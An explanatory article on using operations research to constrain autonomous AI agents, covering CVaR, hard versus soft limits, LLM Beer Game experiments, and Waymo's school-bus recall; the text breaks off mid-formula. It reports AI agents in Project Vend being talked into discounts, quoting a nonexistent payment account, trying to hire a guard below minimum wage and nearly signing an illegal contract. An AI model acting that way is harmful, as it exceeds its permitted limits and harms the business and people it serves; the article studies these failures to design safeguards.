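# Operations research for assured autonomy: enforcing constraints on AI systems and stress testing them for rare, costly failures

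## Assured autonomy and the basic tools of operations research

Assured autonomy means letting an AI system act by itself within stated limits, with tests against adverse conditions and set rules for monitoring, escalation and fallback. These systems place orders with suppliers, dispatch power, route vehicles or assign hospital beds. Much of the mathematics for keeping them within their limits comes from operations research, a branch of applied mathematics that deals with decisions under constraints and uncertainty.

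Ordering stock is a convenient first case because it has a standard test, the Beer Game. In this classroom simulation from the 1960s, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide once a week how much beer to order from the next player up the chain. They cannot talk to each other, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive. Each player pays to hold stock and pays a penalty for orders it cannot yet fill. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models play all four roles and compared the total cost with that of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions.

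On average the models did well. With no special preparation, agents running on GPT-5 mini cost 33% less than the student teams, and agents running on Qwen-3 4B, a small model, cost 77% less. The trouble appears when the same 25-week game runs 30 times with nothing changed:

| Model | Mean total cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
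| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

The two percentages above imply slightly different average costs for student teams, between 5,900 and 6,900. On either figure, the worst GPT-5 mini run cost at least a quarter more than the average student team.

Long and colleagues held customer demand at 4 units every week, so demand does not explain the spread. Orders still diverged from run to run, more so further up the chain and later in the game. Taking a majority vote over 10 or even 100 sampled answers for each order did not help. They attribute the divergence to the models' lack of a stable ordering rule, which leads them to overreact to backlogs and neglect beer that is already on its way. Further training on simulated games brought Qwen-3 4B's mean down to 952 and its worst run down to 1,353, a large improvement, though the worst run is still 42%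 above the mean. These results all come from simulations with small or already superseded models, so I wouldn't apply the numbers to a real warehouse.

A good average record does not show how bad the bad runs are, or what happens in cases too rare for the tests to contain. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, quantify the second problem. If a system runs for $n$ hours without a failure, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it survives another $n$ hours is about 50–50. Airliners need a catastrophic failure rate of about one in a billion per hour. To support that by testing alone, engineers would have to run the system for about 115,000 years, or for more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. Engineers therefore also examine how the system works and put limits around the parts they cannot examine.

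### Where operations research comes from

*The Origins of OR*, published by the field's professional society, INFORMS, traces "operational research" to a British wartime name for fitting radar into Royal Air Force tactics. By 1941 the term covered any research that helped officers plan operations. Most of this research was data gathering and simple statistics. For instance, analysts at RAF Coastal Command proposed that depth charges explode at 25 feet instead of 100, since a submarine that had just spotted the aircraft had no time to dive deep. The share of submerged U-boats sunk rose from 1% to 7%.

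Advanced mathematics became central to operations research only after the war, when the field turned into a civilian profession. George Dantzig's simplex algorithm of 1947 gave planners a general way to solve linear programs, the simplest of the problems described next.

### Decisions, limits and rules

A *decision variable* is a quantity that the decision-maker chooses. Suppose a warehouse agent can order $x_1$ units from a cheap supplier at 4 dollars each and $x_2$ units from a more expensive one at 6 dollars each. The *objective* is the quantity to minimize or maximize, here the total cost, $4x_1 + 6x_2$. A *constraint* is a condition that the choice must meet. In this example, the warehouse needs at least 50 units and has room for 80, and the cheap supplier can deliver at most 30. The *feasible set* contains every choice that meets all the constraints. It includes ordering 30 units from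 the cheap supplier and 20 from the other, but not 30 and 60, because the warehouse cannot hold 90 units.

Written out, the problem is

$$\min_{x_1,\,x_2}\; 4x_1 + 6x_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 50 \le x_1 + x_2 \le 80,\quad 0 \le x_1 \le 30,\quad x_2 \ge 0.$$

This is a *linear program* because the objective and the constraints contain only weighted sums of the variables. The lowest cost of any feasible order is 240 dollars, achieved by buying all 30 cheap units and 20 of the others.

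A *mixed-integer program* also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. Suppose the more expensive supplier ships only in crates of 12. The linear program's solution would then require one and two-thirds crates. Rounding down leaves the warehouse eight units short, and rounding up while keeping the 30 cheap units costs 264 dollars. The best order is two crates and 26 cheap units, for 248 dollars. Whole-number variables can also represent yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to switch on a generator or send a truck. Mixed-integer programs are generally much harder to solve than linear programs of the same size.

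Telling a language model about a limit is less reliable than giving the limit to a solver as a constraint. In one case in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026), GPT-4o acknowledged a maximum inventory of 80 units but still gave faulty ordering advice. Across 70 randomly generated inventory problems, using the model for the conversation and an optimiser for the calculation worked clearly better than using the model for both.

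So far we have assumed that the warehouse's needs are known, which is rarely true. A *scenario* is one complete way the uncertain quantities could turn out, such as demand of 40 units on Monday and 70 on Tuesday, with Tuesday's truck a day late. A *probability distribution* assigns a probability to each possibility, such as 70% to a daily demand of 40 units, 20% to 70 and 10% to 100. A *policy* is a rule for making decisions from what the agent has observed so far, such as "when stock falls below 20, order enough to bring it back to 80".

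Policies matter because today's order changes tomorrow's stock and therefore tomorrow's feasible set. A language model with a prompt is also a policy, but a random one, because the same history can lead to different orders. In the Beer Game, those differences change every player's stock and backlog, which affect later decisions.

### Five properties of assurance

Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, define assurance as a property of the whole system in operation, including the rules and people around the model. It has five parts, which for the warehouse come to roughly this:

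- *Feasibility*: every order stays within the budget, the storage space and the other constraints, at each step along the way.
- *Robustness to shift*: the system still performs acceptably when conditions move away from the data behind it, for example when a strike doubles delivery times.
- *Detectability*: measurements reveal that something has gone wrong, such as orders that swing more and more from week to week.
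- *Recoverability*: there is a safe way back, perhaps by handing control to the simple reorder rule above.
- *Auditability*: people can later reconstruct what the system observed, what it ordered and which rule applied.

Dai and colleagues want each property to have a measurable signal, an action agreed in advance and a named person responsible for escalation before a system gets more authority. For example, if orders fluctuate beyond a threshold, the reorder rule takes over from the agent, and a supply manager decides when the agent may resume.

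The paper is a design proposal and does not test whether systems built this way fail less often. Simchi-Levi is also an author of the Beer Game study, so the two papers are not independent. But parts of the idea have long been in use. Power-grid operators already have to keep supply equal to demand and keep the network stable after specified equipment failures. Regulators can also act on a single kind of violation, whatever the average record. Dai and colleagues cite a Waymo recall, disclosed in December 2025, over software that could make driverless cars pass stopped school buses.

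Bloomfield and Rushby use the word somewhat differently. They call a system "assured" when there are good reasons to believe that it will never or very rarely cause certain harms, and they put a number on "rarely", such as once in a million demands. Assurance is then the work of justifying that belief. This use complements the first, because a warehouse could have all five properties on paper without anyone having good evidence that they hold.

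### Expected loss and CVaR

Suppose 100 equally likely scenarios describe next month under some ordering policy. In 95 of them the policy costs 1 (thousand dollars, say), in four it costs 10, and in one it costs 200. The *expected loss* is the average over all scenarios, with each scenario's probability as its weight:

$$\frac{95 \times 1 + 4 \times 10 + 1 \times 200}{100} = 3.35.$$

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases. The worst 5% here are the four scenarios that cost 10 and the one that costs 200:

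$$\text{CVaR}_{0.95} = \frac{4 \times 10 + 200}{5} = 48.$$

The subscript 0.95 marks where the worst 5% begins. A more cautious policy costs 4 in every scenario, so its expected loss and CVaR are both 4. A planner who minimises expected loss picks the original policy, and one who minimises CVaR picks the cautious one. The right choice depends on whether the business can survive a loss of 200.

*Value at risk* (VaR), an older measure related to CVaR, is the smallest loss level that at least 95% of cases do not exceed. In this dataset VaR is 1. If the worst scenario cost 2,000 instead of 200, VaR would still be 1, but CVaR would rise to 408.

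*Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) gives the exact definition of CVaR, which averages the losses over a stated share of the worst scenarios and counts only as much of the scenarios at the boundary as is needed to make up that share. For the worst 10%, that means averaging the five high-loss scenarios and five of those with a loss of 1, which gives 24.5. People often describe CVaR as the average of all losses at or above VaR, but this can be badly wrong for a finite list of scenarios. VaR here is 1 and every loss is at least 1, so that average covers all 100 scenarios and gives 3.35, the ordinary mean. Averaging only the losses strictly above VaR would give 48 again, which is too high.

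Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that makes CVaR practical to optimise. They developed it for investment portfolios, but it applies to any losses $z_1, \dots, z_q$ in $q$ equally likely scenarios:

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta = \min_a \left\{ a + \frac{1}{(1-\beta)\,q} \sum_{k=1}^{q} \max(z_k - a,\, 0) \right\}.$$

Here $a$ is a trial threshold, and the sum is the total amount by which losses exceed it. With $\beta = 0.95$ and $q = 100$, the divisor $(1-\beta)q$ is 5. A threshold of 0 gives 67, a threshold of 1 gives $1 + (4 \times 9 + 199)/5 = 48$, and a threshold of 20 gives 56. Every threshold from 1 to 10 gives the minimum, 48, and the lowest of these thresholds is VaR.

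A solver can choose the decision and the threshold together, without first sorting the scenarios or finding VaR. If the losses are linear in the decision, replacing the "max" for each scenario with an extra variable turns the whole problem into a linear program. The same substitution turns an upper limit on CVaR into a set of linear inequalities, as *An Operator Splitting Method for Large-Scale CVaR-Constrained Quadratic Programs* (2025) describes.

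CVaR depends on scenarios that it cannot supply. The single loss of 200 contributes 40 of the 48, so an error in that entry could change the result greatly. Sarykalin and colleagues warn that CVaR can perform worse than VaR on new data when the model of the extreme losses is poor. Ordinary testing may also miss those losses. In 30 random runs, as many as in the Beer Game study, the chance of never meeting the scenario that costs 200 is $0.99^{30}$, or about 74%. If testers miss it, the expected average loss in their runs is about 1.36, and their CVaR estimate cannot exceed 10. They would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the scenario at least once.

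### The order of the work

Someone who builds such a system first decides how much authority to delegate, and more authority requires more formal structure (Dai and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox). The builder then specifies the limits as constraints and enforces them, so that an order outside the feasible set never reaches a supplier. Where a learned component matters to safety, engineers try to verify its properties by proof. They stress test the whole system by searching for scenarios like the one that costs 200, and they can plan for errors in the probabilities themselves with distributionally robust optimisation, which guards against the worst plausible distribution. They monitor the running system and keep a simpler policy ready to take over. Finally, someone, preferably not the builder, judges whether the evidence supports the claim that the system is safe enough. These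 steps rarely run strictly in order, because a failure found in a stress test usually sends the builder back to the constraints.

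## Why more autonomy calls for more formal structure

An ordering agent might only suggest quantities to a human buyer, or it might place the orders itself. According to Dai and colleagues' autonomy paradox, an agent that places orders needs more explicit limits, harder tests and clearer rules than one that only suggests them, even though autonomy usually means fewer rules. Organisation researchers had already used the phrase to describe how professionals who can answer email from anywhere gain control over their hours but end up working nearly all the time.

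### The argument step by step

An agent with a low error rate can still make many errors if it acts quickly and at large scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gets one order in 1,000 badly wrong. A buyer who asks it for 20 suggestions a week will see about one bad suggestion a year. If the same agent places 10,000 orders a day for a retail chain, it will place about ten bad ones a day, some 3,500 times as many.

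People also check less of what the agent does. If the buyer catches nine in ten bad suggestions, a bad order gets through about once in ten years. Nobody can read 10,000 orders a day, so the retail chain will miss nearly all of its bad orders. People who rarely intervene are also often slow to take over when they must. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, add that more autonomy gives the machine its own decision cycle, which may run at a very different speed from the human one. Many failures arise where the two cycles interact. In their fictional example, an AI system recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If its recommendations change often or take too long to understand, a busy controller may start to ignore them or accept them without understanding them.

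A bad order also affects the agent's next decision, because it fills the warehouse, ties up money and makes the supplier think that demand has risen. Errors are then no longer independent. An agent that overreacts to the results of its own mistake can make things worse each week.

Finally, rare cases cause much of the harm. In the earlier example with 100 scenarios, the one scenario with a loss of 200 contributes 2.00 of the expected loss of 3.35. Even if the agent had no loss in the other 99, about 60% of the expected loss would remain.

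Expected damage grows with autonomy if the agent stays the same. Formal structure can limit that damage, and so can making the agent more accurate, but structure is easier to check. Engineers can inspect the code that enforces a spending cap. With testing alone, they would need about three million orders without an error to show, at 95% confidence, that an agent errs less than once in a million orders.

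### Six dimensions of delegated authority

"More autonomy" can mean a wider choice of actions, a larger budget or a slower human veto. Dai and colleagues therefore describe delegated authority along six dimensions. They call the dimensions measurable but do not specify scales, so the entries below are only one way to fill in the dimensions for a warehouse agent.

| Dimension | As an adviser | As an operator |
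|---|---|---|
| Action scope: what the agent may do | Suggests quantities for 40 routine products | Orders any product and chooses the supplier |
| Commitment authority: what it may bind the firm to | Nothing | Up to $20,000 per order |
| Action latency: how soon a decision takes effect | The next working day | Within seconds |
| Override structure: who can stop it, and how | A buyer must approve each order | A buyer can switch the agent off |
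| Coupling over time: how far earlier actions shape later ones | A buyer corrects the stock plan each week | Each order builds on the results of earlier ones |
| Guardrail tightness: how narrow the enforced limits are | A warning when storage runs short | Software blocks every order outside the feasible set |

Adding up the six to get one autonomy score would make little sense, because override structure and guardrail tightness describe the controls around the agent, and coupling over time depends as much on the warehouse as on the agent.

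The dimensions also interact. Dai and colleagues pair commitment authority with override structure because together they mark where the agent's authority ends and a person's begins. Suppose the agent places one order a minute and the buyer needs an hour to notice a fault. The agent can commit the firm to 60 orders of $20,000 each, or $1.2 million, before anyone steps in. Even if the buyer reacts within ten minutes, the exposure is $200,000. A $50,000 cap on total daily spending would limit the day's exposure to that amount, whatever led the agent to order.

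### Solver, guardrail and architect

When an AI system has little autonomy, operations research acts as a solver. For example, it turns a demand forecast into a good ordering plan, and a person decides whether to follow it.

With partial automation, the formal structure becomes a *guardrail*. The AI system proposes an order, and a separate program checks it against the hard constraints and risk limits. The program may also replace an order that breaks them with the nearest one that satisfies them.

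Dai and colleagues see operations research as the *architect* of fully autonomous operations. Practitioners design the rules under which agents act: what each agent may do and see, which limits none may break, how to settle conflicts, and when people take back control.

Power grids have already moved partway from planning individual actions to setting rules for automated equipment. Operators used to calculate adjustments with a method called optimal power flow and then make them by hand. As more of the equipment reacts automatically, engineers spend more effort on reserve requirements and operating limits that every controller must satisfy. Managers of robotised warehouses likewise set zones, priorities and rules that prevent deadlock, rather than planning each robot's route. Both still need solvers and checks to support the rules.

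### Evidence from the Beer Game

The Beer Game study by Long and colleagues tests part of this argument. Each agent pays 50 cents a week for every case in stock and a dollar for every case it owes. The study varies the agents' skill and the rules around them, but the agents always control their own orders. It can therefore show whether structure helps an autonomous agent, but not whether agents need more structure as their autonomy increases.

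The simplest rule is a budget. An agent that has run out of stock can't place a huge panic order, because the software won't let it spend more than it has. In 20-week games the budget had these effects on average cost:

| Model | No budget | With budget | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,351 | −39% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,608 | −25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 | 1,235 | −41% |
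| Qwen | 728 | 708 | −3% |

For Llama 4 Maverick, the budget also reduced the standard deviation from 46% to 37% of the mean. That is still a lot of variation, so a limit on spending removes only some of the bad decisions.

The student teams are a weaker benchmark than the headline savings suggest. Those savings come from these 20-week games, in which 11 student teams had an average cost of 3,207. Seven of the teams spent less than GPT-5 mini's average, but four very expensive teams raised the student average. Long and colleagues also left out two extreme student results, a 20-week game that cost 208,920 and a 25-week game that cost about 79,900, while the worst of the 25-week model runs described earlier cost 8,912. Students can have disastrous runs too, and a budget might well have helped them.

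### Agent bullwhip

Supply-chain researchers have long studied the *bullwhip effect*, in which a small change in customer demand causes larger and larger swings in orders further up the chain. The divergence between repeated runs described earlier also grows further up the chain, and Long and colleagues call it the *agent bullwhip*.

Let $q_{k,t}$ be the order from tier $k$ in week $t$, where tier 1 is the retailer and tier 4 the factory, and let $D$ be customer demand over the whole game. The variance of the order has two parts:

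$$\operatorname{Var}(q_{k,t}) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}[q_{k,t}\mid D]\big)}_{\text{from customer demand}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}(q_{k,t}\mid D)\big]}_{\text{from the agents themselves}}.$$

Running the game repeatedly with the same demand removes the variation in orders that comes from customers. In the standard game, customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that. The constant demand of 4 mentioned earlier was used in a separate experiment. Orders still vary in both, slightly at the retailer and widely at the factory.

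A simplified model gives an idea of how quickly the spread can grow. Each tier orders enough to bring its stock up to a target, counting beer on its way and subtracting what it owes. The target is $\theta$ times a forecast of incoming orders, plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The forecast puts weight $\lambda$ on the latest order and $1-\lambda$ on the previous forecast. Long and colleagues prove that the agents' own errors then give the orders of tier $k$ a variance of at least

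$$2\sigma^2\left(1+\Gamma+\dots+\Gamma^{k-1}\right), \qquad \Gamma = 1+2\theta\lambda+\frac{2\theta^2\lambda^2}{2-\lambda}.$$

With weekly orders and a two-week delivery time, $\theta = 3$ is a common choice. If $\lambda = 0.2$, then $\Gamma = 2.6$. The lower bound is $2\sigma^2$ for the retailer and about $56\sigma^2$ for the factory, 28 times as much. If each agent's target is typically off by one case, the factory's orders vary by at least seven or eight cases. The model fixes delivery times and allows negative orders, and language models may not follow its ordering rule. But it shows how small random differences can become large ones even when demand doesn't change.

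It also helps explain why majority voting failed, since any randomness that remains after the vote still grows on its way up the chain. But a vote over 100 samples should remove most ordinary noise. The lack of a stable ordering rule, which Long and colleagues blame, could explain why it didn't. If a model answers 8 half the time and 20 the other half, a vote is equally likely to return 8 or 20, whether it draws 10 samples or 100. This is only a possible explanation, because the study doesn't report how the answers were distributed.

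### Training instead of a cap

The same study also suggests that competence can replace some structure. Long and colleagues trained Qwen-3 4B on simulated games with varying demand. They compared the costs that followed each decision with the costs that followed the same role's decision in the same week of other games, then adjusted the model to make the cheaper decisions more likely. One model learned from all four roles. Four copies of it then played, each with only its own role's information. These are the results over 30 runs of 25 weeks:

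| Qwen-3 4B | Mean cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Untrained, with a spending cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Trained, no cap | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The approximate costs are calculated from the reported percentage reductions. The cap and the training reduced the relative spread by about the same amount, but the training lowered the mean much more. No trained agent ordered more than 100 cases in any week. Adding the cap to the trained model improved the results only slightly.

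That counts against a strong version of the autonomy paradox, which holds that only external limits can make an autonomous agent reliable. Still, 30 runs without a disaster are compatible with a disaster rate of nearly 10%, at 95% confidence, and all of these runs used the same demand pattern. A cap limits spending even in situations nobody has simulated, but it can also block the right order during a real surge in demand. The cap in this study allowed each agent to spend twice total customer demand, a figure the experimenters knew in advance but a real planner would not.

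Training also needed structure: a simulator, a cost for every decision and someone able to train one model for the whole chain. When Long and colleagues trained four separate models instead, each on its own role's costs, the result was worse than no training. They attributed this partly to missing information about system-wide costs. But their best shared model also learned from each role's own costs, so sharing the model may have mattered more than the choice of reward.

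The paper contains several other inconsistencies:

- The text gives the spread across models as 26% to 45% of the mean, while the accompanying table has 52% for Llama 4 Maverick.
- The text credits Qwen-3 4B with savings of 77% and 80% against students and 3% from the budget, but these match rows that the detailed table labels Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, a different model.
- The budget saves "Qwen-3 4B" 3% in the 20-week results and 22% in the 25-week results. The length of the game, the model or both could explain the gap.
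- The printed student average for 25 weeks is 6,739, but the six results behind it average 6,239.

This doesn't change the main pattern, which is that caps and shared training both help. But the 3% figure is poor evidence that a good model hardly needs a cap.

A separate Beer Game study casts some doubt on training as a substitute for rules. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek and GPT models and drew customer demand at random from a known, stable distribution. Orders still became more variable up the supply chain, both with these models and with agents trained by reinforcement learning to maximise each stage's own profit. With a simple fixed rule that follows recent demand, the researchers found no statistically significant amplification ($p = 0.37$), though that doesn't prove there was none.

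The two studies differ on which information agents should share. Jiang and colleagues found that sharing stock and backlog data made orders less variable for all four of their single-type teams. Long and colleagues found that sharing current customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38%, but that sharing data on stock and shipments often made the bullwhip effect worse. Anyone designing operating rules would have to retest them for each model and setting.

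### Project Vend

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had an autonomous agent running on its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model manage a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose products, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Some of its limits were only sentences in a prompt. In a piece also titled *Project Vend*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes instructions that the agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero and that it should not place orders "excessively larger" than its storage space.

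The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost because it quoted prices without looking them up. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It often agreed to discounts when customers pushed for them, and it went back to offering discount codes within days of announcing an end to them. Anthropic thought many of these mistakes came from a lack of good tools and careful prompts, but it also expected more capable models to do better.

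Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a much healthier business. The agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had customer-tracking software and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Its instructions required it to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. Anthropic sums up the lesson as "bureaucracy matters" and counts these compulsory procedures among the most effective changes.

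Another change was less successful. Anthropic added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as the shopkeeper's boss. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Cash ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. Dai and colleagues warn hospitals against this arrangement because a second model often shares the blind spots of the one it checks. A boss that customers can also persuade does not limit losses the way a fixed minimum price would.

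We can't tell from Project Vend how much the procedures achieved by themselves, because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed together. The agent also never had full authority. It couldn't make payments, so a person still had to approve its purchases. The two agents were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions months in advance, until an employee pointed out that US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper agent also tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. A short list of permitted transactions, enforced in software, could have stopped both without anyone having to know the relevant law. A third experiment, with a marketplace, had followed by April 2026, according to *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026).

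### Empirical law or design rule

The autonomy paradox is mainly a design rule. Dai and colleagues write that more autonomous systems "should, by design" have more structure. To establish it as an empirical law, researchers would have to run the same agent as an adviser and as an operator, with and without a cap in each role, and check whether the cap helps the operator more. Neither the Beer Game studies nor Project Vend made that comparison.

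The rule also depends on what counts as structure. If simulator training, better prompts and a second AI system count along with hard limits, almost any improvement will seem to confirm the rule. A narrower version is more useful: before an agent gets more authority, there should be a limit on the damage it can do, and that limit should hold however the agent behaves. The $50,000 daily cap is such a limit. A good record could justify letting the warehouse agent order more kinds of product under the same cap. Raising the cap is a bigger step because the agent could then lose more on its worst day, and its record on ordinary days provides little evidence about that day.

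## Writing safety limits as constraints

A cap of $50,000 a day is easy to write as a constraint because it is already a number. Most safety rules start as sentences, such as "stop for a school bus", and someone has to turn them into conditions that software can check. The work goes roughly in this order:

1. List the harms that the rule should prevent.
2. Name quantities that track those harms and that the system can measure.
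3. Write the limit as an inequality in those quantities.
4. Fix the time span over which the limit must hold.
5. State the assumptions, for instance about sensors and brakes.
6. Test the formula on cases whose right answer is already known.

The third and fourth steps involve choices with large effects, and the warehouse shows them more simply than a car does.

### Hard limits and penalties

No decision may break a hard constraint. A *soft constraint* only adds a penalty to the objective when a decision breaks it. Suppose the warehouse has room for 80 units, could buy up to 100, and earns 5 dollars on each. If the designer makes storage a soft limit with a penalty of $\lambda$ dollars per excess unit, the software maximises

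$$5x - \lambda \max(x-80,\,0).$$

With $\lambda = 3$, ordering 80 units gives 400 and ordering 100 gives $500 - 60 = 440$, so the solver returns 100, which overfills the warehouse by 20 units. With $\lambda = 6$, ordering 100 gives only 380, so the solver returns 80.

The break-even penalty is 5 dollars, the profit from one more unit of space. Operations researchers call this the constraint's *shadow price*. If the profit per unit rises to 8 dollars next month, so does the shadow price, and a penalty of 6 dollars is no longer enough, even though the storage rule hasn't changed. A squared penalty, $\lambda(x-80)^2$, is worse because the best order is then $80 + 5/(2\lambda)$ (or 100, if that is smaller), which exceeds 80 for every finite $\lambda$.

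Penalties suit outcomes that the firm is willing to trade off against other goals, such as late deliveries. Too many hard limits can also leave no feasible decision, a practical problem that penalties avoid. A designer might therefore keep hard limits for physical impossibilities and serious harms, and use penalties for the rest.

### Always, or with a stated probability

Some limits depend on chance, so no decision can guarantee them. A *chance constraint* requires such a limit to hold with at least a stated probability:

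$$\Pr\big(g(x,\xi) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Here $x$ is the decision, $\xi$ is the uncertain quantity, $g$ is positive when the limit is violated, and $\alpha$ is the probability of violation that the designer accepts. In the earlier example, demand is 40 units on 70% of days, 70 units on 20% and 100 units on 10%. The warehouse needs 70 units in stock to cover a day's demand with 90% probability. It needs 100 units for 95% probability, but 100 units do not fit in the building.

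The time span matters just as much. If the warehouse covers demand with 90% probability each day, and the days are independent, it avoids a shortage for a full 30-day month only about 4% of the time. A 90% chance of a month without shortages requires a daily probability of about 99.65%. A chance constraint also treats a shortage of one unit and a shortage of 30 alike. When the size of the breach matters, a limit on CVaR is usually better.

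### Structural and semantic limits

Dai and colleagues separate *structural* constraints, which determine whether a plan can work at all, from *semantic* constraints, which regulate the content of an output. Three common structural constraints are flow balance, capacity and integrality:

$$I_{t+1} = I_t + u_t - d_t, \qquad 0 \le I_t \le 80, \qquad x_2 = 12k \text{ with } k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

Tomorrow's stock $I_{t+1}$ equals today's stock plus deliveries $u_t$ minus shipments $d_t$. Stock must fit in the warehouse every day, and the expensive supplier sells only whole crates of 12. These are structural limits, as are the power-grid rules mentioned earlier.

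A semantic limit might forbid the agent from mentioning one supplier's prices in an email to another. Checking it usually takes a person or another model, and either can misjudge the text. A program can check structural limits, such as the amount in stock, with arithmetic. If a plan ships 90 units from a stock of 80, nobody can carry it out, however well the agent explains it. Dai and colleagues therefore argue that prompts and penalties are no substitute for enforcing structural limits.

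Many rules need both kinds of check. A system can calculate whether a car has passed a certain point, but it has to recognize whether the yellow vehicle ahead is a school bus with its signals on.

### What went wrong with Waymo's school-bus rule

The Waymo recall mentioned earlier covered software in 3,067 vehicles. Some of them had stopped for a school bus, or begun to stop, and then driven on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo gave its account of the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. A car waiting for a bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and moved off to clear the road.

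That feature already existed, but the trouble began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. The new predictions led cars to wrongly treat themselves as obstacles. A rule that used to work can fail when another component starts supplying it with different estimates, so engineers need to rerun the rule's test cases after changes elsewhere in the software.

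Waymo's remedy prioritized staying stopped for the bus over clearing the way. If a designer expresses two such goals as penalties, the same failure occurs whenever the penalty for holding up a bus is larger than the penalty for passing it.

### From the sentence to a formula

The Texas *Transportation Code* requires drivers approaching from either direction to stop before they reach a school bus that has stopped for students, if the bus's visual signal is on. They may not proceed until the bus starts moving again, its driver signals them to go, or the visual signal turns off. They do not have to stop for a bus on a separate roadway, but a left-turn lane alone does not make two roadways separate.

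The main harm is a car hitting a child. A first attempt at a formula might use only the car's speed $v_t$:

$$\min_{t < t_{\text{bus}}} v_t = 0,$$

where $t_{\text{bus}}$ is the time at which the car reaches the bus. In words, the car must come to a standstill at some point before the bus. This covers only half the law. A car that stops and then drives past satisfies the formula, and that is the behaviour behind the recall.

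A better version defines when the car must wait. Let $a_t$ be 1 while the signal is on, $m_t$ be 1 once the bus has moved off, $w_t$ be 1 once its driver has waved the car on, and $q$ be 1 if the bus is on a separate roadway. Each is otherwise 0. Then

$$H_t = a_t(1-m_t)(1-w_t)(1-q)$$

equals 1 exactly when the car has to wait. Let $x_t$ be the position of the car's front bumper along its planned path, and $x^{\text{stop}}$ the point where that path enters a protected zone, say 10 metres around the bus on every side. The rule becomes

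$$H_t\,(x_t - x^{\text{stop}}) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The inequality always holds when $H_t$ is 0 and requires the car to stay outside the zone when $H_t$ is 1. A second condition, $H_t v_t = 0$ from the first standstill onwards, stops the car from creeping forward while it waits.

Known cases show the difference between the versions:

| Case | Right answer | First version | Second version |
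|---|---|---|---|
| Car stops, then passes with the stop arm still out | Violation | Allowed | Violation |
| Car stops on a side street, then drives around the front of the bus | Violation | Allowed | Violation |
| Car passes a bus on the far side of a physical barrier without stopping | Allowed | Violation | Allowed |
| Bus driver waves on a car that has stopped | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The side-street case comes from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car approached the bus from the right and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove down the other side past the stop arm. A formula written only for cars behind the bus and oncoming cars would not cover this.

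The second version still needs an assumption about braking. At 35 miles an hour, a car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs about 41 metres to stop, even with no reaction delay. If the signal comes on when the car is 20 metres from the zone, moderate braking cannot keep it out. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) calls it a *false rejection* when a test fails a car for something it could not have avoided. The designer could exempt cars that had less than $v_t^2/(2b)$ metres left when the signal came on, where $b$ is the assumed braking rate.

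But an exemption can hide bad driving, because a car that approaches a bus too fast would qualify more often. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo about every car that passed a bus preparing to load, such as one whose stop arm was just starting to extend. To cover those cases, the car should slow down as soon as a bus seems about to stop.

Tests can also be too easy. In an example from Li and colleagues, a car meets a green light and can drive through without changing speed, so a careful car and a reckless one both pass. They call the resulting error *false acceptance*. A test with a parked bus and no signals would have the same weakness.

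### When the car does not know the answer

The formula uses the true state of the signal, but a car has only an estimate. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was loading students. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes how the car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

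Anyone who checks the second formula against the video will find a violation. A program in the car that accepted the assistant's answer would have set $a_t$ to 0 and found none. One remedy is to let the car go on the grounds that the signal is off only when

$$\Pr(a_t = 1 \mid \text{everything observed so far}) \le \varepsilon$$

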